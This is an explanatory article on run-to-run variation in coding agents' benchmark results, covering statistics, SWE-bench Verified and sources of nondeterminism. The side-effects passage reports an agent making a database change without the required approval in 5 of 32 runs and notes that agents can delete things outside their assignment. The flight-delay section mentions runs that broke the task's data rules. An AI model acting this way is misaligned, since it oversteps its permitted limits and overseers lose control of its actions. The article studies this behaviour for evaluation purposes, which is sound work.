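# How coding agents' results vary from run to run, and what that means for evaluation

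## What a coding agent does in one run, and what can change in the next

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. Someone gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the code, changes it and returns the result, usually without anyone intervening. Given the same task again, the same agent will often write different code, and it may succeed in one run and fail in the other.

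This variation makes agents hard to judge. Developers publish test scores with each new model, buyers compare the scores, and OpenAI uses them in decisions about safety and deployment. But a published score usually comes from one attempt at each task, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes as standard practice across research papers, model releases and public leaderboards.

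### One bug report, one run

In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the call `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` once crashed because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a user's report of the bug as an example of a well-posed test task.

An agent's attempt to fix the bug goes roughly like this. The harness, the program around the model, sends the model a prompt containing the bug report, the location of the code and a list of tools. The simplest harnesses offer only the command line. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that searches the code for `kernS`. The harness runs the command in a container (a sealed-off computing environment), adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Next the model might open the file, edit it, and write a short script to check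 whether the crash is gone. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an agent working on 150 tasks of this kind took 61 steps per run on average, and 8% of runs hit the cap of 100.

The grader then determines whether the run succeeded. Here it is a set of tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, such as one that checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The others passed before the repair and must still pass after it, in case the agent has broken something else. The run counts as a success only if every test passes.

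A run is one complete attempt from a fresh start; other writers call it a trial, attempt, sample or rollout. Its trajectory is the full record of the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The agent is the model and the harness working together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it the same way. The harness can greatly affect results. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one. The gaps are smaller now, but they remain. On the *SWE-bench Verified* results page kept by Vals AI, a company that tests models, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% in one harness and 76.4% in another.

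### Where chance comes in

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average for its Claude models at about 3.5 English characters. At each position the model computes a score *z* for every token it could write next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature *T* controls how random the draw is:

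probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If one token scores one point higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Even so, two runs at temperature zero often differ because of the hardware and the serving software. Some evaluators cannot change the temperature. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

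The random draws come from a number generator that starts from a number called the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws if everything else stays the same, so Shen and colleagues used a new seed each time they restarted their agent to get new draws. Setting a seed does not guarantee identical results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that OpenAI lets users set one but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

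A single different token can change the rest of a run because the model reads its own output as it continues. Bjarnason and colleagues followed two runs of one agent on a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over a `Paginator`, the object that splits a long list into pages. The temperature was zero, and the first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched inside one file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second examined the surrounding code more carefully and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the failure back to the change in wording, though a single pair of runs is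 not enough to rule out some later choice as the cause.

### SWE-bench Verified

The SymPy and Django tasks both come from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that most studies of this variation use. Each of its 500 tasks is a real issue from one of 12 Python projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The hidden tests come from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue.

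The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contained many tasks that no agent could fairly pass. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. OpenAI published the 500 that remained in August 2024. The developers estimated that fewer than one in ten of these would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 33.2% of them.

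The benchmark has since become too easy for leading models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.00% on September 1, 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and judged that 59.4% of them had faulty tests or descriptions. They also found that every leading model they probed could reproduce the human solution or the exact wording of some tasks, which is evidence that the material was in the models' training data.

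A score of 97% is surprising given the two findings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that about 82 tasks are faulty, and OpenAI considered these extremely difficult or impossible to solve as posed. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so unless someone had repaired the tests in the meantime, it passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Remembered solutions are probably part of the explanation.

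SWE-bench Verified has no agreed successor. OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The research group Epoch AI still publishes results on the older benchmark but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, the older benchmark is still useful as a link to earlier work.

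The benchmark has kept more of its value for research on variation. Repeated runs on the same tasks compare an agent with itself, so an inflated score matters less. The agents in these studies also tend to be open models that score well below the maximum, and many tasks can succeed in one run and fail in another. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, agents' average scores ranged from 16.4% to 63.8%. However, a model that has memorized a solution probably behaves more consistently than it would on new work, so the studies may understate the variation that a user would see.

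### The success rate of a single task

An agent might attempt the SymPy bug ten times, passing six times and failing four. How often it fixes the bug is then more useful to know than whether it can. The per-task success rate, *p*, is the probability that this agent succeeds at this task in one run. Shen and colleagues define *p* for a fresh start and a fixed limit on steps. Changing the model, harness or limit may change *p*.

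Six passes in ten give an estimate of 0.6. The true value could be some way off, just as a fair coin can land heads six times in ten. Two measures describe the spread:

- The standard deviation is the typical distance of single results from their average. For results scored 1 or 0 it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), here about 0.49.
- The standard error is the typical distance of an estimate from the true value. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.49 / √10, or about 0.15.

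An agent that passes six runs in ten could easily have a true pass rate of 0.45 or 0.75. Increasing the number of runs to forty would halve the standard error.

Success rates differ widely from task to task. Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of the 150 tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time, never solved 28, and had mixed results on the other 45. The average success rate over all runs was 0.68, but few individual tasks had a rate close to that.

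An agent that fails a task in every run may still be able to solve it occasionally. A task with a success rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of going unsolved in eight straight runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare* (2026) reports that a small model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then solved 7 of those 83, but those 7 tasks accounted for only 10 successes in 664 runs. The unmodified agent might have managed about as many with more tries, so the paper does not credit the modifications.

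An overall score can hide these differences, because it can stay nearly the same while the agent solves different tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent of the same name on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, but it solved 32.67% of them at least once across the six runs.

### What differs between two runs

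Scores record only one difference between runs, the grader's verdict. On tasks like these, the verdict seldom changes because the grader is inconsistent. Shen and colleagues graded 46 patches (sets of code changes) a second time and got the same result for every one. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. In one task from OpenAI's audit, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to choose that name. Graders can also accept incorrect patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a project, SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 top-ranked agents.

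Two runs can both pass and still deliver different code. In *AfterVibe* (2026), researchers had a model write code twice from the same specification. When both versions passed, their text similarity averaged 0.888 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests can also miss some of what an agent delivers. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined edits that the task did not need. Many were extra tests, which a reviewer may welcome. But of the unneeded pieces of program code that the researchers could probe, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising an error on closely related inputs.

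Runs with the same verdict can also differ in the steps the agent takes. *AgentLens* (2026) studied 1,815 trajectories and classed 10.7% of the passing ones as lucky because the agent had retried blindly, undone its own progress, skipped checking its work or done things in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. A lucky pass counts in full towards a score, though it seems a weaker reason to expect another pass.

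The cost of the same task varies a good deal from run to run. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each task of SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited the same files more often in the more expensive runs.

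Side effects are changes that nobody asked for, and a test of the repaired code may miss them. The clearest figures come from office work rather than coding. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents tasks on business databases, one of which required them to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a tester who watched only one run would have had an 84% chance of missing this. A coding agent with a command line can also delete or overwrite things outside its assignment.

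### Noise, risk and diversity

How an evaluator should treat the variation depends on the decision they have to make. When ranking two agents, it is noise. Six passes in ten against seven in ten on one task doesn't show which agent is better. For someone who must rely on a single run, the variation is a risk. An agent with a success rate of 0.6 fails four runs in ten, and its chance of succeeding three times in a row is only 22% (pass^k, with *k* = 3). When there is time and money for several runs, the variation provides useful diversity. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 94% (pass@k), but this helps only if a selector, such as a test suite, another model or a person, can identify the run that worked.

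## Measuring how much runs differ

To measure how much an agent's results vary, an evaluator runs it several times on the same tasks without changing anything. How much variation the evaluator finds depends on whether they compare overall benchmark scores or results on individual tasks. A benchmark score may move by only a point or two from run to run while a tenth or more of the tasks switch between pass and fail. On a single task, one run may score nearly three times as high as the next.

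### Setting up the runs

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one machine-learning task in unusual depth, and other evaluators could copy much of their procedure. They ran six agents 52 times each. Every run began in a new container with the same starting code, four processor cores, 6 GB of memory and an allowance of 40 experiments, and nothing carried over from earlier runs. They used one version of each harness throughout. They also ran every agent on every machine, because otherwise a slow machine could make an agent look weak.

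Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the models on a hosted service, whose operator can change the software or the routing at any time, so the variation they measured includes the effects of any changes made during the runs. Evaluators can't prevent such changes, but they can look for drift. In a follow-up with a larger model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the first half of the runs with the second half, and the averages agreed to four decimal places.

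Scoring the same work twice also helps separate variation in the scoring from variation in the work. In one study, rerunning a delivered program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002, while two different runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average. Nearly all of the variation therefore came from what the agent delivered.

The results belong in a grid with a row for each task and a column for each run. The average of a column is the score of one run, and the standard deviation of the column averages measures how much the score varies from run to run. The average of a row estimates the agent's success rate on one task. Many evaluators publish only the column averages, so readers can't work out the results for each task.

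An estimate of spread is itself uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation after three runs extends from half the estimate to six times the estimate. It narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate after ten runs, and to between 0.84 and 1.24 times after 52. The range between the highest and lowest score has the further drawback of growing with the number of runs, typically from 1.7 standard deviations with three runs to about three with ten.

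### Whole-benchmark scores

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. In the simpler harness at temperature 1.0, it averaged 31.4%, and its ten scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who ran the agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have measured 28.8% and then 32.4%, and reported an improvement of 3.6 points.

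A fault in one piece of software is unlikely to explain the variation, because the team used two harnesses, only one of which they wrote, and ran two models on their own hardware and the third through its maker's service. The paper's abstract reports a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points at temperature zero, but that is true of only some configurations. Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in one harness, while DeepSWE-preview had 1.0 in the other.

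The number of tasks limits how far chance can move a score. If *N* tasks vary independently and task *i* has success rate *p*ᵢ, then

standard deviation of one run's score = √(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *N*

The standard deviation of the score across runs is largest when the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, where it equals 1/(2√*N*) for *N* tasks. For 500 tasks, this maximum is 2.2 percentage points, and the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report, from 0.7 to 1.8, all fall below it. For 40 tasks, the maximum is 7.9 points.

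More recent models vary too. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeb*, had coding agents build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests. After every request, another AI model tested the application in a browser. The main score, called Grade, runs from 0 to 1 and allows for users who give up after a poor result. The team ran seven commercial models three times each on the whole benchmark:

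| Model | Average Grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The gap of 0.001 between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 is far smaller than either model's run-to-run noise. The table also understates that noise, because Nukrai and colleagues divided by the number of runs when they computed the standard deviations. The usual formula divides by one less than the number of runs and gives values 22% higher.

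Some of the spread arises because Grade penalizes early failures more than late ones, so two runs with one equally bad failure each can get very different scores. An agent that does half of the first request and everything afterwards gets 0.50, because many users would have left at the start. An agent that does everything except half of the last request gets 0.95, although it did the same amount of work correctly.

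*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest swings. It asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents. For the improvement tasks, it scored the unimproved agent again as a baseline for each coding agent tested, which produced four or five scores for the same program on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of these scores was 4.5 on the τ³ benchmark, 7.8 on OSWorld, 10.4 on BrowseComp, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench.

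These tests had between 25 and 100 tasks each, so their scores should vary more than those of a test with 500, but size explains only part of the variation. If tasks are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed 7.9 points on TerminalBench and PinchBench, which had 40 tasks each, or 5.0 points on BrowseComp, which had 100. Luck can inflate an estimate from four or five scores, but hardly by this much. Something probably raised or lowered the results of many tasks together, such as trouble at a model service during one session. An evaluator who runs all the repeats on the same afternoon could easily miss this kind of variation.

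### Verdicts that change behind a steady score

Scores change little between runs because gains and losses mostly cancel. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, two runs will give different results on that task with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 48% when *p* is 0.6. If an average share *f* of the *N* tasks switches between two runs, the standard deviation of the score is √(*f* / (2*N*)).

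If 100 of 500 tasks switch between pass and fail from one run to the next, the standard deviation of the score is only 1.4 points. The same calculation also gives the number of switches from the standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points in two of their configurations, which implies that about 50 and 100 tasks, respectively, switched between any two runs.

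The benchmark *AgentLens*, by Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, shows this on a small scale. (It shares its name with the study of lucky passes but is separate work.) It has 16 programming scenarios, and each agent attempts them once with a neutral user and once with a rude one, both played by a language model. The team ran GLM-5.1 five times on the resulting 32 cases. They picked a mid-range model on purpose, because it would expose variation. The overall quality index barely moved, with an average of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But the results of the automatic checks were much less steady:

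| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others, and about eight would change result between any two runs. This is less visible in the index partly because the pass rate makes up only a sixth of it, and the other five parts are ratings by a judging model. If the cases vary independently, the pass rate alone would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Some of the changes may come from the simulated users, who do not behave identically each time.

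Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, found the same pattern on Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. They ran an agent based on the model MiniMax M2.7 under two conditions. In one, a simulated user gave feedback whenever a first attempt failed. This feedback couldn't affect the first attempt itself, so they treat the first attempts in the two conditions as repeated runs. The agent passed 18.0% of tasks at the first attempt in one condition and 16.4% in the other, but 113 of 980 tasks switched between passing and failing. The scores differ by only about 16 tasks, so roughly 64 tasks must have switched one way and 49 the other. With a stronger model, GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks switched.

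However, the two conditions are not perfect repeats. If the agent fails a task twice, the harness skips the rest of the project and counts every skipped task as a failure. Feedback that helps the agent pass an early task it would otherwise fail also lets it reach later tasks, which changes how many first attempts can succeed.

Twenty projects allow a cleaner comparison because the agent received no simulated feedback in either condition. It solved 34.5% of tasks within two attempts in one condition and 31.2% in the other. On one project, the rate fell from 50% to 0%. Its success rate on second attempts was almost the same in both conditions, at 46.2% and 45.9%. A few early failures had kept it from completing long stretches of later tasks. When tasks depend on each other, the formula for independent tasks understates how much a score can vary.

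When a developer updates an agent and reruns the tasks it used to pass, some will fail even if the update changed nothing. A single new failure is therefore weak evidence that the update broke something.

### One task, 52 runs

A pass-or-fail result gives little information about how good a piece of work is, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose a task with a finer score. They gave each agent a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked the agent to improve the predictions. They then tested the resulting program on a million flights the agent had never seen.

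They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

The six agents combined three harnesses (pi, Hermes and OpenCode) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). The table leaves out ten of the 312 runs because they broke the task's rules on data:

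| Agent | Average AUC | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

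The best and worst agents' average scores differ by 0.0095. The median standard deviation across runs of the same agent is 0.0107, so an agent's scores typically vary more from run to run than the averages differ between agents. If scores follow a bell curve, one run of the weakest agent would beat one run of the strongest about 28% of the time.

The agents raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 on average, and the standard deviation, though small in absolute terms, is between a third and a half of that gain. A user who runs an agent once could get almost no improvement or about twice the average.

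This is one task with two fairly small models, and results on other tasks may vary by more or by less. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of their tasks three times with each of three coding agents, and some of the results were much further apart. On a task that required adding features to DeepTutor, a tutoring program, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. An evaluator who had seen only the two lower scores would have concluded that the agent reliably gets about 33. On another task, building an agent that repairs bugs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.0, 33.3 and 56.8. These figures also include some noise from scoring, because the programs the agents built use a language model themselves and do not behave the same way every time.

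Three runs are too few to show that a change has made an agent steadier. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told an agent to write its own test cases while building a program that makes slides. The standard deviation fell from 12.6 to 4.5. But with three runs in each group, the standard deviations of two equally variable agents would differ by at least this factor in about 23% of comparisons.

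### Differences among successful runs

In 2023, Ouyang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same programming problems several times and often got programs that behaved differently (*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*). ChatGPT then wrote its answer in one go, without tools or tests. An agent can check its work before it finishes, so one might expect its successful results to be more alike.

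The flight-delay task suggests that large differences remain even among successful runs. All 302 runs that kept to the rules improved the program, so a test that only checked whether the new version beat the old one would have passed them all. But the improvements ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0547, so the largest was almost 80 times the smallest.

The agents also took different approaches. In one run with a larger model, the agent trained a second program to tell the evaluation flights from the training flights, and used it to decide how much weight to give each training flight. The approach was inventive, but the run ranked only 38th among that agent's 50 runs that followed the rules.

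The measured spread between runs depends on the test data. The million test flights came from 2006, as did the flights agents could use to check their progress. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from 2007, the improvements shrank to a third and the spread between runs halved. Some runs had apparently done better because their programs suited the 2006 data, and a user who needed predictions for later years would have gained less by picking the best run.

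In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the documentation, error handling or style of existing code without changing what it does. They used automatic checks to test whether the code still worked as before, then scored the code that passed by how many more quality rules it met than the original. Over five runs of OpenAI's Codex on 188 tasks, the share of valid outputs that passed the checks ranged from 62.7% to 68.6%, and the average quality improvement ranged from 12.4 to 13.4.

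For most agents in this study, runs differed more in how often the code passed the checks than in how much better the passing code was. But each quality score is an average over many tasks, so large differences on single tasks could cancel out, just as tasks that switch from pass to fail offset tasks that switch from fail to pass in a pass rate.

Two working programs can also differ in security. Xue and colleagues cite an early audit of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, which found that about 40% of its suggestions might be vulnerable. That figure does not measure how often the same request produces both safe and unsafe code, but at that rate it could easily happen. An evaluator who cares about security should therefore scan every passing run.

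Costs vary from run to run even after averaging over a whole benchmark. In experiments by Nukrai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $8.85 per application on average, with a standard deviation between runs of $1.14, or 13% of the mean. The standard deviation for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 20% of its mean cost, even though its Grade varied less than Opus's.

### Whether stronger agents vary less

A standard deviation is hard to interpret without the average, because an agent that always fails can be perfectly consistent. When Xue and colleagues ran the mini-SWE-agent harness with GPT-4.1, an older model, the quality improvement was 0.0 in all five runs. Nearly all of the agent's outputs were valid Python, but only 4.8% of those passed the checks.

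The term *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero for tasks that an agent almost always solves, as it is for tasks that it almost never solves. If the tasks vary independently, the score of an agent that averages 97% on SWE-bench Verified can have a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points across runs. A leading model will therefore look steady on that benchmark, mainly because few of the tasks have uncertain outcomes, but its results may vary a good deal on harder work.

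The score ranges reported by Bjarnason and colleagues and the findings on switching verdicts come from agents that perform well below the best. Among these agents, the more capable ones were not much more consistent. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points.

The newer commercial models that Nukrai and colleagues tested show no clear trend either. Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol had the highest Grades and the smallest spreads, which fits the idea that stronger models vary less. But Haiku 4.5 varied less than both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which scored far higher. The spread for Sonnet 4.6 was seven times that for Fable 5. With three runs each, two equally variable models would differ this much by chance about 4% of the time, and there are 21 pairs among the seven models,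 so the gap may be due to chance.

The follow-up by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka is the best test of whether a larger model gives more predictable results, because it changed the model and had enough runs to measure the spread well. They replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in all three harnesses and ran each combination 52 more times. The average AUC rose by 0.0091. The confidence intervals they give for this gain imply standard deviations of roughly 0.010 to 0.012 for the larger model, about the same as for the smaller one, so its results were no more predictable.

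## Finding where the differences come from

The spread between repeated runs combines the effects of several causes. The model's output is sampled at random, the server may round numbers differently at different times, the agent's container may run short of memory, and the grader may score the same work inconsistently. These causes have different remedies, and an outside evaluator can do nothing about some of them, so it is worth finding out which ones matter before paying for more runs.

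### Randomness by design

At any temperature above zero, software draws each token at random, so an evaluator should first find out what temperature a run used. This has become harder because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from every request in which the model reasons before it answers. They must also remove `top_p`, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers who use them can't choose a temperature and can only average out the randomness over repeated runs.

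Some services ignore the temperature setting instead of rejecting it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, does this for Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator who requests temperature zero there could easily report the results as "temperature zero" even though the model sampled as usual.

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, can also differ. According to Epoch AI, some harnesses set a fixed level themselves or adjust it as they go, and the evaluator cannot see or correct what they do.

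People who run an open model on their own hardware have more control and can set the temperature to zero. If random draws were the only cause of variation, every run would then produce the same text.

### Why temperature zero still varies

In practice the texts still differ. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. His explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions.

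Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 23.4 and 23.4. The exact answer is 1276.8.

- From left to right, 1230 + 23.4 = 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. Then 1250 + 23.4 = 1273.4, which rounds to 1270.
- With the small numbers first, 23.4 + 23.4 = 46.8. Then 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. He took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

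The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server processes requests in batches to make better use of the GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large models). When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum across several cores and add up their subtotals at the end. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result.

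Batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user's request may share a batch with three others at one moment and fifty the next, which can change the last digits of the scores used to choose the model's next token. This usually makes no difference, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would return exactly the same answers. Many people attribute the variation to the GPU's cores, which work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, because they believe the chip adds up the results as they arrive. Some operations do depend on which core finishes first, but a language model does not normally use any of them when it computes its next token. In one test, multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave results that were identical to the last bit.

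Renting a private server doesn't solve the problem, because an evaluator usually runs many tasks at once and these share batches. Agents wait for different lengths of time while their tools run, so the batches are unlikely to be the same twice. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models on their own machines, and the scores at temperature zero still varied.

To measure how much the text can change, he also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

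Most of these differences wouldn't matter to a reader, but some change whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. A coding agent has many more chances to diverge, because it calls the model dozens of times in a run, while each of these problems needs only one short answer.

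### What repeatable output costs

He fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order wastes some of the chip's capacity. In a test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its normal software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved kernel for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, cut the 55 seconds to 42, about 1.6 times the normal time.

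The slowdown can be much larger on models that need several GPUs. Xin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, and found that each token took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal. *LLM-42* (2026) also reports that if one request in a batch needs repeatable output, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which cut the server's output by 56% in one test. A company that serves thousands of customers has little reason to accept that loss for a few evaluators.

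Newer designs are meant to keep the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these kernels already add in a consistent order, and that much of the variation arises because the server switches between kernels as the batch size changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used, and each token then takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. Detent must be tuned for the expected traffic to reach this speed. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, because most fast kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the shape stays the same.

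Evaluators who run open models can already turn on batch invariance in vLLM by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still labels the feature as beta. It works on recent NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel chips, and its developers have tested it with several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. They list several smaller Qwen3 models but not Qwen3-32B, which Bjarnason and colleagues used, though unlisted models may also work.

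The page's example runs at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed. If the probabilities are identical each time, the same seed produces the same draws, so an evaluator can repeat a model's output exactly at its normal temperature. Setting the temperature to zero is not necessary for repeatable text and does not guarantee it.

### Number formats and chips

The number of digits the format keeps also matters. Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only about two or three decimal digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps slightly more, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

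*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the three formats on four small models at temperature zero. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The BF16 figure is about as large as it would be if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right.

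The effect was smaller on a larger set of easy programming problems, where the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.67 points in BF16 and 0.37 in FP32. The length of its answers was much less stable than its scores, typically varying by about 5,500 tokens between set-ups for the same problem in BF16. This also makes the cost of a run hard to predict.

Yuan and colleagues show how close the probabilities can be where two answers diverge. In one BF16 answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". Such near ties were common in the two models that reason at length, and their answers also contain more of them because they are longer. On 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of one model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in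 FP32.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, and He quotes that passage as an example of the mistaken explanation. Their measurements don't depend on that explanation, because they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware and recorded the results.

Their claim that rounding adds further noise when models sample at random is less convincing. They averaged 16 sampled runs per set-up on the competition problems, and in BF16 the averages had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 points across set-ups. Ordinary random draws can move such an average by up to 2.3 points. Rounding probably just prevents a fixed seed from repeating the same draws, so an evaluator who fixes the seed gets about as much noise as one who doesn't.

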